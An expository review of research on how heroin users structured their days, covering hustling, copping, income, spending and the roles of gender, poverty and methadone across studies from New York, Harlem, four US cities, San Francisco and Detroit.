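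The men divided the day into three kinds of event: hustling, copping and "getting off", which meant injecting the heroin. If getting off went well, it left the user "straight", meaning not sick. Hustling paid for copping, copping supplied the heroin for getting off, and getting off left the user well enough to hustle again.

The chain could break if police arrested the user (a "bust"), another user cheated him (a "burn"), or someone took his money or heroin (a "rip-off"). Much of the men's planning went into avoiding these risks. They had to choose a dealer, a safe place to inject, and a way to get "works", the injecting equipment.

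Agar returned to this vocabulary in 1974, in *Talking about doing*. Anthropologists usually sorted a people's words into classes and subclasses, as with plant names. Agar found that this was not enough for words about events, which also convey who acts, on what, with what instrument and with what result. "Cop", for instance, implies a buyer, a dealer, a payment and the heroin bought. Agar suggested that users also needed their slang as a standard terminology, much as people in any trade do, though outsiders tended to treat it as a code for hiding things.

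### A day with a failed purchase

An imaginary user needs four bags of heroin a day, at the New York price of $5 each. He wakes at eight with one bag left from the night before. He has injecting equipment and a room, so he can inject at once, and for the next few hours he is free of withdrawal symptoms. He spends those hours stealing, and by one o'clock he has sold the goods for $20. This is enough for four bags, one each for the afternoon, the evening, bedtime and the next morning.

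Now he must choose a dealer. The one he trusts is across town and may not be there. A stranger on the corner has heroin now, and the user is beginning to feel ill, so he spends the whole $20 with the stranger. He goes back to his room, injects the first bag and feels nothing. The stranger has cheated him, and the other three bags are no better.

This sends him back two steps. If the stranger had had no heroin to sell, the user would still have his $20 and would need only another dealer. Instead, he has to hustle again, this time in withdrawal. By six he has raised $10, so he crosses town to the dealer he trusts, buys two bags and uses one. If he can save the other until morning, he ends the day where he began it, with one bag, after hustling twice instead of once.

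A rip-off on the way to the dealer would have had much the same effect. A bust would have ended the sequence and probably left him in withdrawal in a cell. Agar argued that the suspicion psychiatrists sometimes took for a symptom in heroin users was often a sensible response to these dangers.

Agar's study is good evidence that dependent users could plan. The men agreed on what each step required and what could go wrong with it, which would have been difficult if they had drifted passively from dose to dose. The study is weaker evidence about how busy they were. Agar concluded that users spent almost all their waking hours on these three activities or on preparing for them, but nobody had timed them. The total also includes getting off, and so perhaps some of the time in the nod. He also asked the groups to act out copping and injecting, so the tapes were unlikely to include a slow afternoon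 on a street corner.

### Fiddle's bored users

Seymour Fiddle described very different users in *Portraits from a Shooting Gallery* (1967). He sorted them into six ways of living, which he called pseudo, passive, obsessional, paranoid, depressed and retreatist. Only the pseudo life resembles that of the hustler in the other studies. It is mainly the life of the confidence man, who lives by exploiting others, and even he is constantly anxious and takes drugs to make his counterfeit life feel somewhat real.

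In Ferguson and colleagues' summary, the passive life had three variants. One passive user was indifferent because he felt weary or defeated, although he might never have fought for anything. Another looked for a strong person to lean on. The third despaired at his own helplessness and took it out on the people around him. Fiddle's retreatist was afraid of the world, and especially of falling apart, and drugs gave him the illusion of being whole. He differs somewhat from Merton's retreatist, who gives up because he cannot reach his goals by lawful means. Fiddle's indifferent user is closer to the popular idea of the dropout.

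Fiddle's users also complained continually about time. They felt burdened by having to find something to do in a boring world, and might take drugs partly to prevent future boredom. This is hard to reconcile with Agar's claim that hustling, copping and injecting took up nearly the whole day.

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. A man who waits three hours for a dealer is bored but can't do anything else, so he might tell one researcher that he was busy all day and another that the day dragged. Fiddle also interpreted his users through existentialist philosophy, particularly Sartre's, which would have made him attentive to emptiness and anguish, and Sutter's interest in prestige would have drawn him to competition. Still, waiting for dealers can't explain the indifferent user, who felt beaten without having tried. Fiddle presented his six types as theoretically significant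 and did not count the people in each, so indifferent users might have been rare or common on the same streets.

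## Harlem, 1978 to 1982: a day-by-day record of work, income and drugs

Agar's patients agreed that hustling, copping and injecting filled the day, while Fiddle's users complained of having nothing to do, but neither researcher had counted anything. Between 1978 and 1982, Preble helped run a study in Harlem that recorded users' activities day by day. In that study, Johnson and colleagues paid heroin users to come in repeatedly and account for each recent day, including what they had earned, stolen, bought, used and received as gifts. Most earlier figures relied on people's memories of months or years of their lives.

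### A storefront in East Harlem

The project began with a two-year pilot in East Harlem, where Preble already knew many users. The staff opened a storefront office and hired former heroin users with good reputations on the street to recruit participants. Each participant came on five consecutive days to report on the day before, then once a week for four weeks to report on the previous seven days, which gave a record of 33 consecutive days. About a third of the participants returned some months later for further rounds of 28 days. Interviews usually took 30 to 60 minutes and paid up to $10 each.

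For the main study, from 1980 to 1982, the researchers used the records of 132 people from East Harlem and 69 from Central Harlem. These 201 people reported on 11,417 days, an average of 57 each. Three-quarters were men, nearly all were Black or Hispanic, and half had first used heroin at least ten years earlier. Another 37 people started but did not complete 33 days.

Asking about recent days produced lower figures for heroin use. While 63% of participants said they had used heroin daily in the year before the study, only 31% used it on six or seven days a week during the study. Users also tended to claim habits of $50 to $100 a day or more, but even the heaviest group averaged about $40 on the days they took heroin. Johnson and colleagues suspected that people named the amount they would like to use and forgot the days when they had none. If a large habit carried as much prestige in Harlem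 as Sutter found it did in Oakland, users also had a reason to exaggerate.

Participants could still lie about the previous day, so the interviewers compared each person's income with his spending and asked him to correct any discrepancy. They could also check some stories by looking out of the door. Staff saw one man who regularly reported stealing car parts walking down the street with a bumper on his shoulder. They saw another, who said he found customers for a dealer, doing so day after day.

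The study's main weakness is its recruitment rule. Recruiters looked for people with a history of heroin use who were now injecting heroin or taking methadone, spent most of their time on the street or in places such as shooting galleries, and routinely committed crimes. Anyone who met these conditions was active almost by definition. The study was unlikely to include a user who sold heroin from his apartment and rarely went out, or a methadone patient with a job. Johnson and colleagues mention a study from the same years, in and around methadone clinics in the Bronx, New Jersey and Connecticut, whose subjects were often white and had stable employment.

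The team had tried in 1980 to draw a random sample from blocks in East Harlem, but gave up for practical reasons. They warned that their findings could not be generalised even to other opiate users in New York. The study therefore can't show what proportion of heroin users hustled. It is much more useful for comparing heavier and lighter users who all lived on the street.

### Daily, regular and irregular users

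The researchers had meant to study "addicts". They dropped the word during the pilot because many participants went several days without heroin, and the staff could not determine whether these people were physically dependent. They classified participants by how often they used heroin.

The 62 daily users took heroin on six or seven days a week, the 78 regular users on three to five, and the 61 irregular users on two or fewer. Daily users took heroin on 91% of their days, typically about four $10 bags, while irregular users took it on 16% of their days, about two bags.

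These classes are based on average use, so a man who used heroin every day for three weeks and then stopped would probably count as a regular user. Many irregular users were also dependent on an opioid, but got it from a clinic. About 43% of irregular users took legally prescribed methadone during the study, compared with 11% of daily users. The daily users come closest to dependent users in the usual sense, since most had no methadone prescription and had to find heroin nearly every day.

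### What a daily user earned and spent in a year

Johnson and colleagues scaled up the daily reports to give yearly averages for someone who stayed out of prison. They valued drugs at street prices, even when no cash changed hands.

| Yearly average per person | Daily users | Regular users | Irregular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from theft, robbery, prostitution and other crime outside the drug trade | $8,540 | $5,719 | $2,885 |
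| Cash from the drug trade | $2,752 | $1,402 | $1,566 |
| Other cash, including wages, welfare and family | $4,209 | $4,556 | $4,551 |
| Drugs received as pay, or stolen | $4,016 | $1,976 | $605 |
| Drugs, alcohol and cigarettes obtained free | $3,403 | $1,906 | $968 |
| Free meals and shelter | $1,254 | $1,136 | $1,237 |
| Value of all drugs and alcohol used | $17,283 | $9,847 | $5,186 |

A daily user made $11,292 a year in cash from crime. His other cash came from many small sources, including $852 from work and $757 from welfare. The study's own interview fees added $770 when scaled up to a full year. Without those fees, his other cash came to about $3,440.

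He used $17,283 worth of drugs and alcohol, including $13,189 of heroin and $2,864 of cocaine. He paid cash for only about 58% of the heroin, or roughly $21 of the $36 worth he used each day. That $21 is close to the $20 a day that Preble and Casey reported in 1969, despite more than a decade of inflation. He got the rest of his heroin as wages or gifts, by stealing it, or by talking a dealer into accepting $45 for a $50 bag. Preble and Casey's arithmetic assumes that a user has to raise the full price of his habit in cash, so it would exaggerate how much these users had to steal.

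They also lived very cheaply. A daily user spent $420 a year on shelter and $1,183 on food, most of it snacks. Someone else gave him a meal on more than half of his days, and someone else, usually a relative or girlfriend, gave him a bed on more than half. He spent $3,776 in cash on everything except drugs, alcohol and cigarettes, when the federal poverty line for a single person was $4,729. Like the Chicago hustlers who lived with people who provided for them, these users could spend most of their cash on drugs because others covered much of the rest.

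### Steering, touting and copping for others

The drug trade in Harlem offered a lot of casual work besides selling. A steerer directs a buyer to a dealer. A tout drums up customers for one dealer. Someone who cops for others takes the buyer's money to the dealer and brings back the drugs, so the buyer and dealer never meet. One person might do all three jobs in a day, or even in a single transaction, so Johnson and colleagues counted the three jobs together.

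Users did other odd jobs, such as renting out syringes, watching for the police, holding a dealer's stock while he took the money, and injecting people who could not find a vein. Some tested a new batch and told the dealer how far he could dilute it. Others cooked, cleaned and shopped for him.

Dealers and buyers often paid for this work in drugs. A "quarter" was a $50 bag of heroin, and one steerer received half a quarter after five people he sent had each bought that amount. A buyer might give the person who copped for him "a taste", a share of the drugs bought. Daily users earned $2,949 a year in drugs and $1,153 in cash from steering, touting and copping. The total, $4,102, was more than the $2,906 they made from burglary, their largest single source of criminal cash.

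Payment in drugs shortens the sequence that Agar's patients had described, because a tout paid in heroin has already copped when he finishes work. He also works close to a dealer. Johnson and colleagues thought many users preferred these jobs because the returns from other crimes were small compared with the possible penalties.

Daily heroin users earned drugs by steering, touting or copping on 20% of their days, and cash on 12%. They handled about 564 such transactions a year, compared with 122 for irregular users. The record leaves out time spent waiting for customers, so if a tout brings in two customers during an afternoon on the corner, it shows only two transactions.

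### More working days, but no more crimes in each

Daily users earned about three times as much cash from crime outside the drug trade as irregular users did. The day-by-day records show whether they committed more crimes in a day, chose more profitable ones, or committed crimes on more days.

Daily users committed such crimes on 33% of their days, regular users on 23% and irregular users on 14%. On those days, daily users averaged 1.7 crimes, regular users 1.9 and irregular users 2.3. Con games inflate these counts, because three-card monte, a rigged card game played on the pavement, could produce a dozen separate offences in a day. Still, there is no sign that daily users committed more crimes than the others on the days they offended.

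Johnson and colleagues attributed daily users' higher earnings entirely to their extra active days, which is nearly right. Dividing income by active days gives about $70 for daily users, $68 for regular users and $57 for irregular users, so the extra days explain almost all of the gap between daily and regular users, and most of the gap between daily and irregular users. Daily users also earned somewhat more per active day, perhaps because they did more burglary and robbery, which paid around $80 a time, compared with about $30 for shoplifting.

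The records also show many days without income. Daily users received cash from crime, including the drug trade, on 50% of their days, regular users on 32% and irregular users on 25%. Paid work added few days with income, because daily users earned wages on only 5% of their days.

These figures do not fit well with the team's later account of the study. *Taking Care of Business* (Johnson, Goldstein and colleagues, 1986), a four-page summary that reused the title of Preble's paper, describes obtaining drugs as what confirmed heroin users "spend all their time and effort doing". Users were certainly busy on some of the days without criminal cash, since they could be earning heroin directly, looking for a dealer or trying to steal something and failing. A form that asked about money received and crimes committed would probably not record an unsuccessful morning. But daily users took heroin on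 91% of their days and bought it on only 61%, so on many days they used it without buying any. The claim in *Taking Care of Business* is about how users spent their time, which the interviewers did not record in hours.

The recruitment rule also affects this comparison. Irregular users who committed few crimes had little chance of entering the study, so the real gap between daily and irregular users may be wider than it appears here. Leaving out daily users who had a reliable supply and a reason to stay at home would make the gap look wider than it is. These data cannot show which distortion is larger.

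### Whether need drove the work or income paid for the heroin

Heavier users may have worked on more days because they needed money for heroin, or people who earned more may have bought more of it. The difference matters a great deal for predicting whether a user would stop hustling once he had enough.

Some evidence supports the idea that income came first. *Empirical Patterns of Heroin Consumption Among Selected Street Heroin Users* (Johnson, 1984) describes seven people from the pilot, and the three who used heroin nearly every day were a successful burglar, a street dealer and a versatile and successful criminal. The daily users in the project also took very different amounts on consecutive days, which suggests that the amount depended partly on what they could get. And when a dealer pays his tout in heroin, working more is almost the same as using more.

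However, daily users did not earn noticeably more than regular users on each active day. They mostly went out more often, which counts against the idea that they got their heroin by being better criminals. A defender of the income explanation could reply that some people are more energetic and happen to spend their money on heroin. Feldman's account of bold youths who were the first to try heroin would fit this.

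The spending records make that reply less convincing. Daily users got two and a half times as much cash from crime as irregular users, yet they spent no more on food, clothes, rent or recreation. Their total spending on things other than drugs, alcohol and cigarettes was slightly lower, though the difference was not statistically significant. Cocaine purchases were also similar in all three classes. Almost all the extra money went on heroin. Energetic people with ordinary wants would probably have spent some of it on a better place to live.

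Johnson and colleagues cite research in Baltimore by John Ball and his colleagues on 243 male heroin users, who reported committing crimes on 248 days a year while addicted and on about 41 days a year while not. Permanent differences in energy or talent would not easily explain this sixfold gap, because each man is compared with himself. However, the men were recalling a decade or more, and a man may give up heroin and crime together because he has married, found a job or moved away.

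The need for heroin doesn't explain all the hustling in Harlem. Irregular users made $4,451 a year in cash from crime but spent at most $986 of it on heroin, and about twice that on cocaine. Many of them also had methadone to hold off withdrawal, and they still stole. Some people therefore kept hustling when withdrawal wasn't forcing them to. Methadone patients in general may not have, because the recruiters had looked for people who routinely committed crimes.

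Comparing days in the daily records could have taken the question further. If need drives the work, a user should be more likely to steal on a morning when he has no heroin left. If income drives the use, a large theft should lead to more heroin use that day and the next. Johnson and colleagues compared people in their 1983 report and left comparing days to later papers. From the evidence they published, the need for heroin seems to better explain why daily users went out on so many days, while what they earned or received probably determined how much they used each day.

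### The day after a windfall

One participant's case came close to showing what a user does when he suddenly has plenty of money, which Preble and Casey could not observe because of rising prices. Ben Q., as Johnson and colleagues call him, was a 41-year-old daily heroin user who usually sold marijuana cigarettes on the street. He and a partner broke into a drug dealer's apartment and took more than $16,000 in cash, of which Ben's share was $8,235. It was the most lucrative crime anyone reported during the study. Four days earlier, he had burgled the same dealer and taken $500 in cash and $500 worth of heroin.

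Ben gave $4,000 of the money to his wife, who was angry about the burglary but took it. The rest would have covered an average daily user's cash spending on heroin for more than six months. The next day he was back on the street selling marijuana cigarettes. When the interviewer asked why, he replied, "What am I going to do? Stay in my apartment all day?" He said he liked to hang out and sold joints when he did, and added, "I don't like to be bored."

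On that day Ben was not working to avoid withdrawal. His explanation supports Preble's view that users got something from street life besides heroin, although he seems to have wanted company and something to do rather than the challenge Preble emphasised. He had plans for the money, including a computer course and perhaps a down payment on a house or a business, but he carried out none of them and went back to his usual routine. The money was enough for six months of heroin, not a permanent supply, and the interviewers recorded only the beginning of those months, so Ben might have slowed down once the novelty wore off. Soon afterwards, someone in the neighbourhood described him to the dealer, which gave him a different reason to leave the street, and he decided to enter a hospital programme for alcohol detoxification.

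## Ordered working days: men in four cities, women on heroin, and Detroit

Ben Q. had a routine to go back to after his windfall, and so did many other users. A study of men in Chicago, New York, Washington and Philadelphia, published in 1985, and another of men and women in Detroit between 2006 and 2008 both found that users raised money and bought heroin in a fairly steady daily pattern. A study of women around San Francisco, begun in 1977, found that they were at least as busy but led much less orderly lives. Children and the kinds of work open to women probably account for much of the difference.

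### The Heroin Lifestyle Study

The men in the four cities took part in the Heroin Lifestyle Study, which Hanson, Beschner and colleagues (1985) reported in the book *Life with Heroin*. All 124 were Black, lived in the inner city and used heroin regularly. Former heroin users interviewed them in depth. These interviewers could tell when a story about a dealer made no sense, but they might also let a vague answer pass because they thought they knew what it meant.

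The researchers had not expected the men's lives to be so orderly. They got up early and spent many of their waking hours "on the job", which usually meant hustling. The men also kept regular times for other activities, some of them conventional. Walters, who wrote the book's chapter on the daily routine, thought they lived in some respects much like people who did not use heroin.

Most of the men took heroin only once a day on average, even though withdrawal usually begins within twelve hours of a dose. Either they put up with several hours of mild withdrawal each day, or they were less dependent than users who need three or four doses a day, perhaps because the heroin they bought was weak. Hanson and colleagues found that the men adjusted their use to price and availability, and kept their habits within what they could afford.

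Unlike Preble and Casey's user with his fixed daily bill, a man who can manage on less heroin after a bad morning has some choice about how long he works. He fears withdrawal, so he works at least long enough to prevent it, but after that he can decide whether a second dose is worth a few more hours of stealing. Most of these men usually seem either to have decided it wasn't or to have been unable to raise the money.

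### From waking to sleep

According to Walters, the men spent most of their time raising money and keeping up connections. The example below illustrates how this could be true of a day with a single dose. Its clock times and errands are invented.

A man who last injected at two the previous afternoon wakes at six, yawning and with a runny nose. By seven he is out asking a neighbour who repairs cars whether there is any work. There isn't, so at eight he visits his sister, who lends him $5. From nine until noon he steals from shops, and he spends another hour selling what he stole. At one he starts looking for a dealer, and at two he injects.

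He rests until four, partly in the nod, and has something to eat. From four until eight he is out again, raising what he can towards the next day's dose and finding out who has good heroin. He spends the evening at home with the television and a beer, and is asleep by eleven. Of the men, 44.6% said they used other drugs, including alcohol and marijuana, on a typical day.

This man has spent 11 of his 17 waking hours on supply, ten of them getting money and one looking for a dealer. If the neighbour had needed help, the man could have worked for wages until noon instead of stealing from shops, and his day would have looked much like any casual labourer's. If his morning's thefts had gone unusually well, he could have taken the late afternoon off and spent seven hours on supply, about a normal working day.

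### Why the men kept several hustles

The men in the Heroin Lifestyle Study most often named theft as their main hustle, and legitimate work was the second most common source of income. Others borrowed from family and friends, manipulated them, or sold drugs. Hanson and colleagues sorted the men into opportunistic, legitimate, skilled and "dope" hustlers. Most of the men said they avoided violent crime, though people tend to tell interviewers this.

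Legitimate work ranked high among the men's sources of income, which counts somewhat against the view that heroin users reject lawful means of earning. But it usually meant taking whatever jobs came along, and the ranking is based on how many men named each source, not how much it paid. In Harlem, daily heroin users earned wages on only one day in twenty.

Each man preferred the hustle that his skills and contacts made easiest. Few could live by it alone, because any source of income could fail without warning. A shop might install anti-shoplifting devices, a household might fit an alarm, or a heroin customer might turn out to be an undercover police officer. A man who could also borrow, sell or do a day's labouring had other ways to get money when his main hustle failed.

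Suppose that a dose of heroin costs $20. A burglar who makes $60 on half of his days and nothing on the others averages $30 a day. An opportunist who makes $25 on nine days out of ten averages $22.50. The burglar earns more, but if both men spend their money on the day they get it, he goes without heroin on half of his days and the opportunist on only one day in ten.

The advantage disappears if the burglar can save. By putting aside $40 after each successful day, he would usually have enough for the bad ones. But saving is difficult for someone who lives among thieves and would like a second dose that evening. So flexibility paid better in that it brought in money more regularly, though not necessarily more of it over a year. Regular money matters a great deal to someone who will be ill tomorrow without it.

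Some of the people around heroin sellers showed much less enterprise. In Lambert's volume, Reyes Ramos draws partly on fieldwork in cities along the Mexican border to describe how Mexican American men who injected heroin ranked one another. A *tecato bueno*, or good heroin user, paid his own way, might hold a regular job and often appeared to live an ordinary life. A *mediano* waited for someone to invite him into a theft or a purchase. The *cucaracho*, or cockroach, ranked lowest and hung around a dealer's house, hoping to get a little heroin in return for washing the car or running an errand.

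Other users said that the *cucaracho* rarely became dependent because he got so little heroin. The men who bought heroin every day did not count him as a real user, though a passer-by may have taken him for a typical heroin user because he was the one standing about.

### Rosenbaum and the narrowing of options

Neither the Heroin Lifestyle Study nor Preble and Casey's account of street life included women, as Richert (2022) notes in *Taking Care of Business in a Male-Dominated Drug Economy*. Rosenbaum (1979) studied women who used heroin in *Funneling Options*, a doctoral dissertation in sociology. Rosenbaum treated heroin use as a career, in Everett Hughes and Howard Becker's sense of the word, and asked what choices a woman had at each stage.

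Rosenbaum and a colleague, Sheigla Murphy, interviewed 100 women around San Francisco Bay and describe the work in Lambert's volume. They met the first women through a former prisoner's girlfriend, and others through a chain of introductions. They also put up notices in laundromats, supermarkets and hospital waiting rooms, and talked to people who wanted to know what two pregnant women were doing there. These notices could reach women who did the household's washing and shopping but spent little time on the street corners where most fieldworkers looked.

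Each interview lasted two and a half to three hours and covered the woman's childhood, relationships, work and crimes as well as her drug use. The researchers mainly wanted women who were neither in jail nor in treatment. Near the end of the study, when new recruits from the street were scarce, they interviewed ten women in treatment programmes and ten in jail.

Many of the women had found their lives boring and had little money, and the heroin scene seemed to offer excitement, company and sometimes cash. At first it appeared to give them more options. Men often gave heroin to women who were new to it, so a beginner might not have to pay. Boyfriends introduced women to heroin less often than earlier writers had supposed.

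Then the gifts became rarer, and the woman had to pay for a habit she could no longer easily drop. Ordinary jobs for someone without skills or much education rarely paid enough, and the search for heroin made it hard to turn up on time. Illegal work paid better and had more flexible hours. It also led to arrests, and a criminal record closed off many of the jobs she might have gone back to. She might lose her children through neglect or because social services intervened. Rosenbaum called this progressive loss "funneling", a term that the sociologist Anselm Strauss suggested.

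Each step in this account makes the next more likely, so the process is hard to reverse. A woman who wants to stop after five years may have a criminal record, fewer friends outside the heroin scene and scars on her arms that employers may recognise. Rosenbaum and Murphy thought people saw such scars as signs of a wild youth in a man, but as the marks of a "fallen woman" in a woman.

Heroin and class both narrowed these women's lives. Working-class women had fewer options before they started using heroin, and middle-class women could more easily return to conventional life if they had not been to jail too often. A comparison with similar poor women who did not use heroin would have shown how much the drug further limited their lives. Interviewers also asked the women to explain how they had ended up where they were, which may make their lives look more like a steady decline than they felt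 at the time.

### Children, sex work and the day

About 70% of the women were mothers, according to *Women and Drugs* (Rosenbaum, 1996), a later review of the research. Childcare is hard to combine with hustling because a child needs to eat and get to school at about the same times every day, while a dealer may not appear for hours. If someone else supported her, a woman could sometimes use heroin and still look after her children, and caring for them could even limit how much she used. A woman who had to support herself was often out of the house.

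Sex work brought in money quickly, at hours a woman could partly choose. Men who used heroin claimed that it made women's lives easier than their own. Other women passed forged cheques or shoplifted, and Rosenbaum and Murphy thought women had some advantage in these crimes because shop staff were less likely to suspect them than men.

The advantage of sex work was smaller than the men supposed. Rosenbaum explains that women often found the work distasteful, did it because they had few other ways to make a living, and took drugs to block out their feelings about it. The work that paid for heroin therefore gave them another reason to use it. Unlike a thief after a successful morning, a woman in this position may need more heroin than she did before.

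Richert found other obstacles in interviews with 27 women in Malmö, Sweden, who injected drugs, 14 of them mainly heroin and the rest mainly amphetamine. Some said that men kept them out of burglaries and refused them drugs on credit. Buyers offered them less for stolen goods, and dealers charged them more for drugs. If, for example, a man gets $20 for a stolen coat and pays $20 for a dose, a woman who gets $15 and pays $25 has to steal two-thirds more than he does for the same dose.

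The women in Malmö dealt with this in different ways. Some used their sexuality to get money or drugs, some cultivated a reputation for being dangerous, and others kept a low profile and tried to become known as reliable. All of this took effort. But Richert recruited the women at a needle exchange, which more withdrawn people may not visit.

Rosenbaum and Murphy describe the heroin world as chaotic, whereas the Heroin Lifestyle Study later reported orderly days. They say that finding a steady source of good heroin took up most of a user's time. By the time women wanted to stop, getting and using heroin left no time for anything else. They lost jobs and felt constantly on the edge of withdrawal, and their children suffered.

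These women may really have had less control over their days than the men, who used heroin once a day on average and may have had someone else to look after any children. But the researchers also asked different questions. People describing a typical day tend to leave out a week when everything went wrong, though they are likely to dwell on it when telling their life story.

### What methadone changed

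In a second project, Rosenbaum interviewed 100 women who were taking methadone. The clinic gave them a timetable for coming in for doses, paying fees, giving urine samples and seeing a counsellor, all of which were required. Rosenbaum and Murphy report that many felt relieved at first because they had more time, did not wake up ill and no longer had to find money every day.

The women used that time in different ways. Some held jobs and raised their children, while others still saw themselves as part of the heroin world and used methadone as a fallback. Later, many resented the clinic's control over their lives. Women often started methadone because they were pregnant, which gave them an unusually strong reason to want a quieter life, so their relief may not be typical. Still, their relief suggests that the daily search for heroin had been mostly a burden for them, and that Preble and Casey's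 picture of the hustle as an adventure does not fit them well.

### Detroit

Regular jobs were scarce for poor people in Detroit by the time Draus, Roddy and Greenwald studied heroin users there. Their two papers, *I always kept a job* (2010) and *A hell of a life*, draw on the same 109 surveys of income and spending and the same in-depth interviews with 30 of the people surveyed. About three-quarters of those surveyed were men, and many of the men interviewed were in their forties or fifties.

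Nearly all of the 30 had some regular way of making money, and many were proud of it. The rest relied on someone else, usually a partner or close relative, for money, housing or heroin. *I always kept a job* emphasises that many kept to a daily routine and managed their risks, although they had no access to regular legal employment. The paper places them between the user who holds down a normal job and the "righteous dope fiend" whom Sutter described in the 1960s.

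These users managed risk partly by choosing crimes that were unlikely to lead to prison. When they broke the law, they usually stole from shops, collected scrap metal illegally or ran small scams, and they avoided hurting anyone. The study may have selected for this caution, because people who are still using and out of prison at 50 have survived decades in which more reckless users died or went to prison for long terms.

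Average income in the surveys was $2,155 a month, or $25,860 a year, about $4,000 above the official poverty line for a family of four. Heroin took 73% of it, roughly $52 a day, while food and shelter took about 6% each, or about $4 a day apiece. Like the daily users in Harlem, the respondents earned more than their living conditions would suggest.

If someone makes money for eight hours a day and spends 73% of it on heroin, they work nearly six hours for heroin and about two for everything else. This estimate is rough because it treats every hour as equally well paid and relies on people's memory of the past month, which may overstate their habits, as it did in Harlem.

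One man of 48 said that heroin had locked him into a routine. "I know what I'm gonna do when I wake up," he told the interviewer, meaning that he would find heroin and use it. After that he had no plan, and might visit friends or look for a chance to make some money. At night, after he had eaten and used heroin, he sometimes wondered what he was going to do.

*A hell of a life* treats such routines as a form of confinement. It uses the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's idea of "bare life", which here means biological survival without the rights and dignity of a full member of society. A 51-year-old man had qualified as a truck driver after leaving prison in 1980, but employers turned him down because of his record. He now spent his afternoons hustling for spare change at a casino. Another man had a gold ring that he could pawn for $100 when he ran out of money, and it was in the pawn shop most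 of the time.

The two papers differ more in tone than in evidence, since the same steady habits can look like discipline or like a trap. The ring, for instance, was a sensible way to save where cash disappears quickly, but its owner talked about it as one of the things he could not keep because of heroin.

Some of the women were also trapped by their circumstances at home. A 26-year-old mother in a small town north of Detroit attended a job-training programme as a condition of receiving state aid. She also travelled to the city at least once a day to buy heroin, and made up excuses for going. She feared losing her children if anyone found out, which also kept her from seeking treatment. She thought that without heroin she would make a real effort to find a job.

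### Waterston's users as workers

People who didn't use heroin also did the kind of casual work that Detroit's users did. The anthropologist Alisse Waterston had made this point about New York in a 1993 book that drew on dependent users' own accounts of their legal and illegal work. She saw these users as part of a growing class of working poor, many of whom had been pushed out of their neighbourhoods by rising rents. Other writers placed such users in a deviant subculture on the margins of society.

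On this view, a heroin user who washes cars in the morning and steals in the afternoon is a low-paid worker in an economy that offers little steady employment. Draus, Roddy and Greenwald similarly connect the stable habits of Detroit's users with the demands of informal and insecure work. Casual jobs suit heroin users because they often pay cash on the same day, and someone who needs heroin by noon cannot wait two weeks for a pay cheque.

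If Waterston is right, some of the activity that fieldworkers attributed to heroin comes from being poor. People without savings have to find money most days whether or not they use drugs. But poverty alone would not explain why Harlem's daily users committed crimes on more days than irregular users from the same streets.

Users did not always think of their lives as work. *A hell of a life* quotes one of Waterston's informants, an old-timer called Lou, who described the drug addict as "the worm crawling under the ground of society". Sutter, by contrast, heard pride in Oakland.

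### How much of the day went on supply

The men in the Heroin Lifestyle Study spent most of their time on money and connections but kept some regular hours for ordinary life. The women Rosenbaum and Murphy studied had almost no such hours left by the time they wanted to stop using heroin. The Detroit users fell somewhere in between, with a fixed routine until they had used heroin and a looser day afterwards. These accounts don't give a reliable number of hours, but they suggest that getting heroin took many users at least as much time as a full-time job.

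The search for heroin is also hard to separate from ordinary life. When a man does a day's labouring and spends the wages on heroin and rent, his work serves both purposes. The 26-year-old's training programme was an ordinary obligation, but it also kept her state aid coming in, which freed other money for heroin. A strict count would make users look busier with heroin, or more conventional, depending on how it classified such hours.

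The clearest exceptions to the busy day are users whom someone else supplied. In Lambert's volume, Patrick Biernacki describes people who had stopped using opiates without treatment. Some had relied on a spouse or lover to hustle and bring the drug home. When that person died or went to prison, they sometimes drifted away from heroin without quite deciding to. They had apparently never learned to hustle or become attached to the life around it.

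A 43-year-old woman in Detroit had also lived this way for about a year. A man she met on the street paid for her heroin as well as his own so that she would not have to sell sex, and she stopped selling it. The arrangement worked until he began to reproach her for her past and beat her. By the time of the interview she was supporting herself by day labour.

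## Homeless users in San Francisco: Bourgois and Schonberg's long fieldwork

Starting in 1994, the anthropologist Philippe Bourgois and the photographer Jeff Schonberg followed a group of heroin users in San Francisco, many of whom slept under freeways. Few had a partner who could reliably pay for their heroin, and they got through bad days partly by giving one another small amounts of the drug. The group's African American and white members bought heroin together and often slept in the same camps but raised money in different ways, which allows an unusual comparison between them.

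### Twelve years on Edgewater Boulevard

The fieldwork lasted until December 2006 and centred on a street the researchers call Edgewater Boulevard, in a half-derelict warehouse district. Their main account is the book *Righteous Dopefiend* (2009). Its title is a name these users gave themselves, as the users Sutter studied across the bay had in the 1960s. The core group usually had about twenty people, fewer than six of them women. All but two were over forty when the fieldwork began, and nearly all had injected heroin daily since the late 1960s or early 1970s. They also smoked crack and drank cheap fortified wine.

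Bourgois and Schonberg spent nights in the camps and went along when users looked for money and drugs, so they saw parts of the hustle that Agar had to ask his patients to act out. They often wrote their notes side by side to compare what each had noticed, and they checked users' stories against official records where they could. However, some conversations in the book combine several occasions, and some events appear out of order, so a scene is not a timed record of one day.

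The researchers also became a minor source of income. Users constantly asked them for money and favours, and the researchers gave some, because people who never gave anything were shut out of the group.

### Signs, day labour and theft

Two of the users, Frank and Felix, were "running partners" who shared everything they had. Felix sold heroin and received one free bag for every ten he sold. Frank painted signs for local businesses. They split a $20 bag (a quarter of a gram) and needed another one five to eight hours later. Around the clock, that comes to three to five bags a day for the pair. If they took turns providing the bags, Felix had to sell roughly 15 to 25 bags a day to earn his half.

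Other users begged, did odd jobs, collected cans for recycling, stole or drew welfare payments, and most combined several of these. The white users relied heavily on "flying a sign", or standing at a freeway ramp or drive-through restaurant with a cardboard sign asking for help. Bourgois and Schonberg (2007), in *Intimate apartheid*, call this an effective, low-risk way to support a heroin habit. A man flying a sign needs no contacts and no buyer for stolen goods, and his dejected manner makes the police less likely to bother him. It probably takes less activity than any other hustle that fieldworkers have described.

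Raising the money can still take a long time. A user named Petey begged at a Taco Bell drive-through, and another user said Petey stood there for 16 hours. By the book's estimate, a beggar could normally make $2 in a couple of hours even on a bad day. At that rate, a $20 bag would take twenty hours. One morning Petey had enough for a bag after an hour and a half, but in heavy rain drivers would not open their windows. He would have looked idle to passing drivers, though he was raising money for heroin all day.

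Odd jobs tied some users to a daily routine almost as tightly. Many of the shopkeepers who hired white users paid a favourite only enough for a minimum morning dose. The next morning, withdrawal would bring him back to ask for work. The employer benefited from keeping his supply short, since a worker with two days' heroin might not have turned up.

### Evictions and a changing economy

The African American users' parents had held unionised jobs in shipyards, docks and steel factories, as had some of the users when they were young, but most of those jobs had gone. The remaining work was casual and depended on the economy. Schonberg suspected that the dot-com boom explained why a Christmas tree lot hired Carter in December 1998. Carter was the only African American in the group to get a job there.

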